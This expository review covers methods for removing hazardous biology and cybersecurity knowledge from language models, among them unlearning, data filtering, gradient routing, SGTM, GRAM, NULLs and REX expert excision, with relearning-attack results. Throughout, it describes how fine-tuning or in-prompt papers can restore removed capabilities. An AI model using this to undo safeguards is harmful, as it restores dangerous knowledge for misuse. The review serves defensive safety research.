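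In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang also found that forgetting survived a relearning test if it occurred before the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%, but was usually reversible if it occurred later. They found this threshold by trial and error, so other models may need a different one. Deeb and Roger had allowed a rise of 5%, which may be why almost none of the unlearning they tested survived relearning.

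*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) examined where unlearning changes a model's weights. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions of the biology forget set accounted for 36.4% of the variance on harmless text. These directions corresponded to general words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", or even "the", while the weak directions corresponded to details such as a particular viral strain. Within the analysed directions, the top 50 received 34% of the weight change from an attempt to relearn the material and 33–41% of the change from four standard unlearning methods. Unlearning and relearning thus alter largely the same directions, which makes unlearning easy to undo.

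RepSelect weakens the strongest directions before each update. It multiplies the component along direction $i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of that direction and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest strength among the directions it treats. For example, strengths of 10, 5 and 1 give factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Only about 6% of RepSelect's change fell in the 50 strongest directions.

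Across three models and five forget sets, the method reduced the probability of the forgotten answers, measured after relearning, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method did, and MMLU stayed within 1–2% of its original value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of a hazardous biology answer was 0.017 after unlearning and at most 0.033 during relearning. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the three models, the researchers treated all the experts in a layer as a single matrix. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about weak directions and applies it to RMU.

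This is the best evidence so far that changing weights can do more than suppress a capability. RepSelect was designed to avoid the shared directions, and its results lasted longer, so the overlap is probably a cause of reversal and not just a symptom. But the biology forget set held only 567 short texts, which cover a tiny part of what a model knows about viruses. Tendencies were also harder to remove than facts. For text about animal abuse, the probability per token after relearning was only about 13% lower than in the original model. The main comparison is with other unlearning methods, and a model that never saw the material would be a stricter standard. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made that stricter comparison for its own method, using facts about invented authors. The method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent, but not as well as a model retrained without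 the facts.

### Whether it helps to locate the knowledge first

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers a causal test picked out as storing a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit. This challenged many researchers' assumption that an edit should target the place where a model stores a fact. According to *LACUNA* (2026), later work found that successful unlearning did not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. SEUF's result with a random expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite is consistent with this, but its result with one in Qwen1.5-MoE is not.

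*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the usual methods of locating knowledge can pick out the wrong components. They trace which components affect the output, so they may find those that extract a fact from the hidden state instead of those that look it up. Suppose early layers recall that an athlete plays basketball, and later layers use this to output the word "basketball". Damaging the later layers stops the model from giving the answer, but the fact is still in the hidden state, and other components could extract it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* therefore proposes editing the layers that look facts up. If its argument is right, Hase and colleagues' result counts against certain ways of locating knowledge, but leaves open whether a better one would help.

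The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree. In LACUNA, researchers choose which weights will store some new knowledge before the model learns it, so they can check whether an unlearning method changes the right ones. But knowledge confined to chosen weights is probably easier to locate than knowledge picked up in ordinary training, so a method that succeeds on LACUNA could still fail to remove what a model learned about virology in ordinary training.

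## Confining knowledge to removable parts during pretraining

During pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of text, a developer can choose where a model stores some of its knowledge, as LACUNA's designers did. The aim is to confine the model's knowledge of virology to a part that the developer can then delete. In small models, this has worked about as well as leaving the virology texts out of the training data. It can separate bodies of knowledge that would otherwise share weights, but this form of separation does not help if one body of knowledge implies much of the other.

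### Models that never saw the material

Data filtering is the standard for judging these methods. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, some with filtering and some without. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

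Guessing tricks inflate WMDP scores, so the researchers set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on this version, with little loss of general knowledge.

The filtered models also resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's hidden states on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

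O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much, since anyone able to run a hundred steps of training could probably run thousands. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to create.

A filtered model can still use hazardous knowledge supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

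Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request. RepSelect also removed facts more easily than tendencies.

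Filtering has two practical drawbacks. First, it depends on labels, which are bound to be crude when there are hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from O'Brien and colleagues' project catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Second, each training run produces a model with one fixed set of skills. A company that wanted one version with virology for vetted laboratories and another without it would have to pay for two runs.

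### Blocking gradients

After each prediction, training passes a gradient backwards through the network, and this gradient determines how each weight changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking parts of the gradient depending on the text. In their implementation, a layer with activity $x$ passes on

$$x' = m\,x + (1 - m)\,\mathrm{sg}(x),$$

where $m$ is 1 or 0 for each unit and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operation, which leaves a value unchanged but lets no gradient back through it. The two terms always add up to $x$, so the prediction is the same as in an ordinary network. Suppose a layer has units A and B, and for text about viruses $m$ is 0 for A and 1 for B. Both units contribute to the prediction, but only the weights leading into B learn from the error. (The weights leading out of A still change, which became a reason to revise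 the method.)

Cloud and colleagues first used gradient routing to remove a topic from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the total, mentioned forests, trees or woodland. The researchers added extra units to the network and directed the learning from selected words in these stories to those units. After training, they deleted the units and repaired the damage with a little more training on the other stories. When all the unwanted stories were labeled, filtering them out of the training data was more robust to retraining than gradient routing. When some lacked labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but the model performed worse on the other stories.

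Routing can beat leaving the data out because a filter misses every unlabelled story about trees, and the model then learns from those stories as usual. Cloud and colleagues explain their result by absorption. The labelled stories create features in the extra units that are useful for any story about trees. These features are also active on the unlabelled stories and reduce the error there, so there is less pressure for the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In another model, the team routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the hidden state, but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

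The same paper includes a small test on virology. In a model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous-biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the damage was not selective until the researchers had repaired the model with 32 steps on ordinary text. They then tested relearning by retraining the model on only two hazardous-biology texts, which is a very weak test. Its error was still 0.18 higher than the original model's on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The 0.18 gap fell only to 0.17 when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words.

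### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues introduced a revised version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer for the unwanted subject. The training text falls into three groups, depending on how confident a classifier is about each document:

| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
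|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled wanted | All except the reserved weights | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For unwanted text, SGTM calculates all gradients as usual and then discards those for the general weights. This prevents a problem in the earlier method, where such text could still update the weights leading out of a masked unit. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

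Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried to confine memorised text to certain units by masking gradients alone. The general units learned nothing from the confined text, so the model generalised worse. They also came to depend on the memorisation units, which were active throughout training, so deleting those units damaged performance on other text. SGTM addresses this dependence by processing the wanted text without the reserved weights, which trains the model to work without them.

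Shilov and colleagues measured how much the general weights learn from unlabelled documents. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the unlabelled text had improved the model's Spanish only as much as 965,000 tokens would have improved an ordinary model's. The ratio, which they call leakage, is $965{,}000 / 144{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.007$. With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

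Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Even without masking, the gradients from Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, which also supported the absorption account. But Spanish and English stories differ in nearly every word, which probably makes absorption easier than it would be for two branches of biology.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They compared this model with two others trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Each article had a single label, so much biology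 remained in articles about other subjects.

At any level of general performance, SGTM had a higher error on biology than either filter. It also kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. Its main drawback was that the model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

Deleting weights can also raise the error in ways that a little training repairs, so the relearning test is more informative. It measured how much biology text each model needed to match the biology error of a model trained on everything:

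| Model | Training steps | Tokens of biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning the removed knowledge took seven times as much text with SGTM as with RMU, and as much as with the strict filter. Some of this resistance may come from SGTM's slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early, at the same level of general performance as SGTM, the two models relearned at a similar pace in the later stages.

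The models were too small for WMDP scores to be meaningful, so all these results are measurements of prediction error. They are still much stronger evidence of removal than most unlearning studies provide, because the comparison is with models trained on little or none of the material.

### One module for each subject

SGTM produces two versions of a model, with and without one subject. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic, extend this to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the method, which adds a small group of units to every feed-forward network for each subject. The output of a layer becomes

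$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the general part, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router. The label on the text determines which module is on during training, and the developer decides afterwards. Deleting a module removes its weights completely, whereas deleting an expert in Monet leaves both of its halves in the model.

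Training on virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen on such text, but in the main experiment they were updated on half of the batches. Updating them on a larger share makes the model better at the subject but the module less separable. During training on general text, a random module is sometimes switched on so that the general weights work with or without a module.

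The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues scored the models by how far through training an ordinary model reached the same error. If $L^{-1}(\ell)$ is the step at which the ordinary model's error fell to $\ell$, then the compute ratio is

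$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}.$$

For example, if the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps and reached the tested model's virology error at step 60,000, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio near 1 is good for subjects the developer wants to keep, and a low ratio is good for the ones it wants to remove.

In practice, the ratio cannot reach zero, because a model also learns a good deal about predicting virology papers from general text. In a preliminary test on children's stories, a topic whose module was off scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Topics that the researchers kept averaged 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering.

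In the main experiment, GRAM's performance was again close to that of filtering on the general text, the subjects kept and the subjects removed. GRAM needed one training run, compared with five for filtering. After further training on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, the GRAM and filtered models still performed poorly on that subject, while a model treated with the unlearning method MaxEnt had recovered most of its lost performance. But O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their relearning test, so it is unclear how well GRAM would resist an attacker who trained on more text.

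Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a simpler method, did about as well in this setting. It trains a small set of additional weights for each subject on top of a frozen model trained only on general text. It also needs about as much computing power as one ordinary training run, and a developer can leave out any subject's weights. Roland and colleagues note that the small amount of text on each subject favoured LoRA, which may lack the capacity to learn from much more.

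GRAM had a clearer advantage in two other tests. In the first, the researchers switched on all four modules, a combination the model had never trained with. The model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone, whereas combining LoRA's additional weights made predictions worse in every subject. If any subset of the four modules can be switched on, one model provides $2^4 = 16$ versions.

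In the second test, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module on, while filtering and LoRA treated it as general text. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two. This agrees with the findings of Cloud and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues, and absorption is again the likely explanation. The result matters because no developer will have complete labels. But a real classifier makes systematic errors. If it tended to miss hazardous material in computer code, for example, the virology module would train on few labelled examples resembling the text it was supposed to absorb. In their summary of the project, Roland and colleagues include label errors that depend on the data among the subjects for future work.

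The team also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more training data for larger models. GRAM and LoRA performed similarly to filtering at every size. Without a virology module, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology and recovered less with further training. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which the researchers attribute to its settings.

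This trend is less reassuring than it seems, because larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subject they had lost. For example, if a small ordinary model has a virology error of 3.2 and its counterpart without the module has 3.3, while the figures for a large model are 2.6 and 2.9, the large model has lost more relative to its own baseline but still predicts virology better than the complete small model. Someone assessing the risk of misuse needs to know what a model can do, which a growing gap does not measure.

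As with SGTM, the tests measured only prediction error. Nobody has shown that a GRAM model without its virology module fails at laboratory planning, or that the separation lasts through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Confining single documents and datasets

Some developers want to remove a single book or a dataset whose licence has expired, rather than a whole subject such as virology, and ordinary training makes this hard too. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues trained one model on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each, and another on strings of random tokens attached to stories. Removing the memorised material afterwards harmed general performance more when it was natural text than when it was random tokens. They also proved, for a simplified network,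 that training tends to store such text in the directions that already carry general language ability, even when separate directions are available.

Their alternative, MemSinks, assigns each repeated text a random set of "sink" units from a shared pool. These units are active on that text and on only a fraction of others. General units receive conflicting updates from all other text, so what they memorise tends to fade between repetitions. The sinks receive fewer of these updates, so memorised content accumulates there instead. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in error between memorised and unseen text, without harming general performance.

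In June 2026 the same researchers applied the idea to sources of knowledge in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, or NULLs (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). They trained a NULL with a billion parameters on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared units and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. When they switched from an article's own sinks to those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the first article but kept those also found in other articles. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged knowledge of both kinds of fact at similar rates.

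In a second model, all seven Harry Potter books shared one set of sinks. With those sinks turned off, the model relearned the books no faster than a model that had never seen them. By contrast, further training reversed the effect of an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps.

A disabled article's sinks remain in the weights, so anyone who knew how the developer assigned them could switch them back on in a published model. The developer can zero them permanently, but other articles use them too. With 100 sinks per article from a pool of 8,000, two articles share 1.25 on average, so deleting one article has little effect on the others. Deleting 100 articles would leave only $(1 - 100/8{,}000)^{100}$, or about 28%, of the pool. Removing virology permanently would therefore require treating all of it as one source from the start. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that handling requests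 that don't match a source defined before training is an open problem.

Giving each dataset its own expert separates knowledge more strictly. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model trained on public data. The owner of a private dataset copies the model's feed-forward networks to create an expert, then trains only that expert and its entry in the router. The developer combines the experts from different owners, in models of up to 37 billion parameters, and can drop any of them later. No other weights have learned from that owner's data, so dropping the expert removes the data's influence completely. GRAM cannot guarantee complete removal, because its general weights learn from some of the virology text.

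But the guarantee covers a dataset rather than a capability. If the public data also contain virology, the model retains virology knowledge after the developer drops a virology expert. EMO, by contrast, uses no subject or dataset labels, and its router forms the groups.

Modules can also be based on mental functions, as in AlKhamissi and colleagues' *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), which models its specialisation on the brain's. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this kind of organisation also arises without being designed in. But functions like language or reasoning are much broader than a subject like virology, so deleting the module for one would remove far more than dangerous knowledge.

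### Virology and the biology around it

All these methods assume that a model can lose its knowledge of virology without losing much else. This may be false because, as Cloud and colleagues explain, general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon. A model that never saw a text about weapons might learn enough from ordinary biology papers, and a filter broad enough to prevent this could leave the model useless for biology. Confining the knowledge to a removable part of the model does not solve this problem.

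Cloud and colleagues reply that gradient routing might confine a narrower set of skills than a filter can, and so achieve a better trade-off, but they do not expect it to avoid the trade-off altogether. Roland and colleagues concede that if the overlap is too great, both filtering and GRAM will fail.

Their stronger answer is that a developer does not have to destroy the knowledge. A vaccine laboratory could use the model with the virology module on, while the public used it with the module off. This greatly reduces the harm from removing too much, but only for users the developer can and will vet. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it has to choose one version for everyone.

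The experiments give little evidence of how large the overlap is. O'Brien and colleagues tested benign biology with high-school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with WMDP. GRAM's main results average over all general text, so a loss confined to immunology would hardly show. The most relevant evidence comes from the Wikipedia experiment, where removing only the biology articles, a fairly crude cut, made the model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment. A better test would remove hazardous virology and then measure vaccine design, diagnosis and immunology separately.

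### Working out what training left out

A capable model might also reconstruct what it was never taught. When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning and derive missing knowledge. Someone replied that the same question applies to filtering, and defended both methods. If someone feeds a model huge amounts of virology in the prompt, and the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can monitor the prompt and step in before the model produces anything dangerous. The user also needs more computing power to have the model work everything out again than to have it recall the answer.

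This is a reasonable defence for a model behind a company's interface. It is much weaker for published weights, because nobody monitors how people use them, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models readily used abstracts they were given. The researchers note that someone who can find the right papers could read them without the model, but a model that can combine and explain fifty papers would still help a novice considerably.

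There is already some evidence of reconstruction on a small scale. When Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model without certain Wikipedia articles, it still correctly predicted some facts that appeared only in those articles, presumably by inferring them from related ones. NULLs kept the same facts after removal. This is a success by the usual standard, since the model behaves as if it had never seen the articles. If such a fact were dangerous, keeping it would be a failure, and comparing the model with a filtered one would not reveal the problem because both would predict the fact.

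How serious this becomes probably depends on the subject. A model can't work out from general principles how a particular mutation behaved in a particular experiment, so it has to learn much of virology from data. Finding a flaw in a program depends far more on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove, so a model that programs well could rebuild much of a deleted cybersecurity module. The models in these experiments were too small to settle the matter. Those trained by O'Brien and colleagues scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions at the end of training, and a model at that level can derive very little. A model that reasons much better could end up with more of the capability, even if the filter removed exactly the same documents.

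## Moving knowledge into new experts after pretraining

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place before a model learns anything, so they can't help a developer whose finished model already contains knowledge of virology. That developer would first have to gather the knowledge into a part that can be deleted. In *Learning with Recoverable Forgetting*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2022) tried this with image classifiers. They moved a network's knowledge of chosen classes into a "deposit module" with a fifth of the network's parameters. They could later add the module back without further training.

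In October 2026, Jin and colleagues introduced REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which applies a similar idea to hazardous knowledge in mixture-of-experts models. The experts in an ordinary model have learned hazardous and harmless material together, unlike the separately trained experts that Shi and colleagues combined in FlexOlmo.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on the open-weight models Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The first two have 256 routed experts in each of 40 layers, and Gemma 4 has 128 in each of 30. All three use eight routed experts per token. They removed biology and cybersecurity from each model in separate runs, giving six settings. The hazardous text came from the collections released with WMDP, and the general text came from a large set of educational web pages.

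### Copying experts and dividing the training

REX first chooses eight experts in each layer to copy. It scores each expert by the share of hazardous tokens that the router sends to it minus the share of general tokens, much as Bandarkar and colleagues did to find maths experts. REX therefore avoids experts that the router uses heavily for every kind of text.

REX copies the eight highest-scoring experts along with the router's weights for them. It then scales down the originals by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the setting. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, and the method would need much more training. Setting them to zero would severely damage the model's general ability.

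The next stage trains the model on both hazardous and general text, but each kind of text updates only some of the weights. On hazardous text, only the copies and the router learn. On general text, the model runs without the copies, and only the original experts and the router learn. Attention, embeddings and any shared experts stay frozen. REX relies on the tendency of networks to forget old material when they train on something else. Because the original experts are no longer updated on hazardous text, their knowledge of it should fade.

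In four of the six settings, including biology on Qwen3.5, the copies' learning rate was zero, so they stayed as they were when they were made. Training changed only the router and the original experts. The word "relocating" suggests that the copies gradually take in the knowledge, which did not happen in these settings.

Two further losses train the router. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the router's weight that goes to the copies. With the settings for Qwen3.5, the mass loss is

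$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} 6\,\max(0,\ 0.75 - \bar z) & \text{on hazardous text,} \\ \max(0,\ \bar z - 0.02) & \text{on general text.} \end{cases}$$

If the copies receive 60% of the weight on hazardous text, the loss is $6 \times 0.15 = 0.9$, and it falls to zero once they receive 75%.

A copy can still be among the eight selected experts while receiving very little weight, so the rank loss acts on the selection itself. On general text it is the average of

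$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big),$$

where $s_K$ is the eighth-highest score among the original experts, $h_{\max}$ is the highest score among the copies, and $\delta$ is a margin of 0.1. If these scores are 1.20 and 1.15, the copy would not be selected, but it is only 0.05 below the cut-off, so the loss is 0.05. The margin matters because the finished model no longer bars the copies from general text, and the router has to keep them out unaided.

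After this training, the copies received 65–76% of the router's weight on hazardous biology text, up from 17–27%. On cybersecurity, which had much less training text, their share rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. The copies also still received some of the weight on general text. For biology on Intern-S2, that share was 20%, ten times the intended ceiling.

### Excision, cleanup and further training

Jin and colleagues then delete the copies, a step they call excision. They clean up the remaining model by applying RMU, which scrambles hidden states on hazardous text, only to experts in three early layers. Next they put the copies back, train the whole model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, and excise the copies again. One training run gives the developer a complete model for authorised users and an excised one for the public.

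On Qwen3.5, the first excision and the cleanup lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. After the further training and the final excision, it was 42.8%. A model treated only with RMU went from 44.1% back to 78.3% after the same training. To compare the two, Jin and colleagues calculate the share of the removal that each model kept:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{before}}},$$

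where $W$ is the WMDP score and "before" and "after" refer to the further training. REX kept $40.4/50.8$, or 80%, and RMU kept $4.9/39.1$, or 13%. The results for all six settings, in percent, were:

| Setting | Original | REX: before → after | Kept | RMU: before → after | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 → 42.8 | 80 | 44.1 → 78.3 | 13 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 53 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 3 |
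| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 → 41.3 | 83 | 29.2 → 60.8 | 36 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6 | 28.2 → 27.3 | 103 | 27.5 → 40.6 | 56 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9 | 26.3 → 29.8 | 89 | 35.7 → 51.2 | 33 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8 | 29.4 → 34.0 | 79 | 26.8 → 35.7 | 63 |

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods. After the further training, REX had the lowest score in every setting, excluding methods that had severely damaged the model. Its lead over the best competitor was at least 19.5 points in biology but only 1.5 points in cybersecurity on Gemma 4. Each training run used a single random seed, so the 1.5-point lead is weak evidence that REX is better there. The biology scores of 41–43% are below the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues obtained by always choosing the longest answer, so they may partly reflect test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology.

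Intern-S2 is the weak case, since nearly half of the removal in biology disappeared. One possible reason is that the model had extra pretraining on scientific documents, part of it focused on the life sciences (*Intern-S2-Preview*, 2026). This may have spread biology more widely through the network.

### How much the excision removes

The final scores combine the effects of deleting experts and of RMU, which work quite differently. The table separates these effects for biology by giving the WMDP score at each stage, both with the copies in place and with them removed.

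| Stage | Qwen3.5: with | without | Intern-S2: with | without | Gemma 4: with | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After relocation | 81.8 | 62.9 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 76.2 | 70.2 |
| After RMU cleanup | 80.8 | 32.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 71.0 | 33.6 |
| After further training | 81.7 | 42.8 | 78.6 | 55.0 | 76.4 | 41.3 |

On Intern-S2, excision alone lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%, a drop more than twice as large. On Gemma 4, excision alone lowered the score by only six points.

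Jin and colleagues emphasise a different comparison. On Qwen3.5, putting the copies back into the cleaned model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they conclude that the copies store the knowledge. This shows that the copies are sufficient to restore the capability when the rest of the network is present. But the gap between the versions with and without the copies grew from 19 points to 48 during the cleanup, although the copies themselves did not change. Most of the 48-point gap must therefore come from what RMU did to the other experts. RMU either erased a second store of the same knowledge or blocked the knowledge in a way that the copies can bypass.

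A control experiment supports the claim that the excision is selective. In the relocated Intern-S2 model, the researchers deleted eight random original experts per layer and kept the copies. The biology score averaged 78.9% over five random choices, almost the same as the 79.4% before deletion. When they deleted the copies instead, it fell to 64.3%. MMLU was about 82% in both cases. The control covers only one of the six settings, and it is fairly easy to pass because a random expert seldom processes much hazardous text. A harder control would delete the eight highest-scoring experts from the original model without relocation, which would show how much the training adds to simple pruning.

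A further experiment on Intern-S2 suggests that the parts of REX beyond gradient masking do not make the knowledge easier to separate. Excision lowered the biology score from 84.2% to 68.4% with gradient masking alone and from 79.4% to 64.3% with the complete method, similar drops of 15.8 and 15.1 points. The complete method's final score was about four points lower, but its score was already nearly five points lower before excision.

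### Losses in neighbouring subjects

According to the paper's abstract, excising the copies changes Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than 3 points. That figure compares the excised model with the complete REX model, which had already lost some general ability. Before the further training, the excised model scored 77.2%, 5.2 points below the original Qwen3.5's 82.4%.

Most of this loss fell on subjects close to the target. Jin and colleagues split MMLU into ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions, and all the others:

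| Model | Biology and health: original | excised | after training | Other subjects: original | excised | after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 |

The biology and health subjects lost 20 points or more and accounted for 57–75% of the total drop. Further training recovered only part of this loss. Removing cybersecurity caused a similar drop in four computer science subjects, from 81.8% to 58.5% on Qwen3.5. On Gemma 4, it also lowered the score on school maths problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, though further training recovered most of that loss.

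Jin and colleagues regard the loss in biology as a sign of thorough removal. When they applied the same RMU cleanup to the original Intern-S2 without excision, its WMDP score fell to 33.3%, but it still scored 85.8% on biology and health. They argue that RMU had merely suppressed the answers to hazardous questions, whereas excision removes the underlying knowledge. This is plausible, but doctors and vaccine researchers need that knowledge too. REX mainly separates biology from everything else, and an average over ten subjects does not show whether scores fell more in virology than in clinical medicine.

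An authorised user can avoid this loss by using the complete model. After the further training, the complete models scored 2 to 6 points lower on WMDP than the original models given the same training, so authorised users keep most of the capability.

### Training by the developer and training by outsiders

Jin and colleagues motivate REX partly by the fact that people routinely retrain open-weight models after release. Their main test does not reproduce this situation, because the developer trains with the copies in place and deletes them afterwards, while an outsider would have only the excised model. The competing methods had no copies to put back, so their models were trained in the form in which a developer would release them.

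In one of the paper's ablations, which is closer to what an outsider would do, the researchers trained the excised and cleaned model for the same 250 million tokens without restoring the copies. The table gives the WMDP scores in percent, and its last column shows the lowest score any competing method reached after training.

| Setting | Excision alone, no cleanup or training | Trained without the copies | Trained with the copies, then excised | Best competing method |
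|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 42.8 | 76.0 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 55.0 | 75.6 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 70.2 | 55.7 | 41.3 | 60.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 43.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 40.6 |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 45.1 | 35.9 | 29.8 | 40.1 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 48.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 35.5 |

Training without the copies raised Qwen3.5's biology score from 32.4% to 63.0%. Only 40% of the removal remained, half as much as in the main test. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the biology scores returned to almost exactly what they had been after excision alone. The simplest explanation is that training left the effect of the excision intact but undid the RMU cleanup, which had blocked the knowledge in the remaining weights without erasing it. On Gemma 4 and in cybersecurity, part of the cleanup's effect also remained.

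REX still had an advantage in this harder test. In biology, models treated with REX scored about 16 points lower than models given the same cleanup without excision, followed by the same training. But REX's advantage over the best competing method shrank considerably, and it disappeared for cybersecurity on Gemma 4.

Even this ablation is milder than what an outsider could do. The researchers had removed life-science material from the training data, so the biology scores rose without any training on biology. Someone with a collection of virology papers would probably recover more. The researchers also did not retrain a model on hazardous text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with 300 million tokens, or compare relearning with that of a model that had never seen the material.

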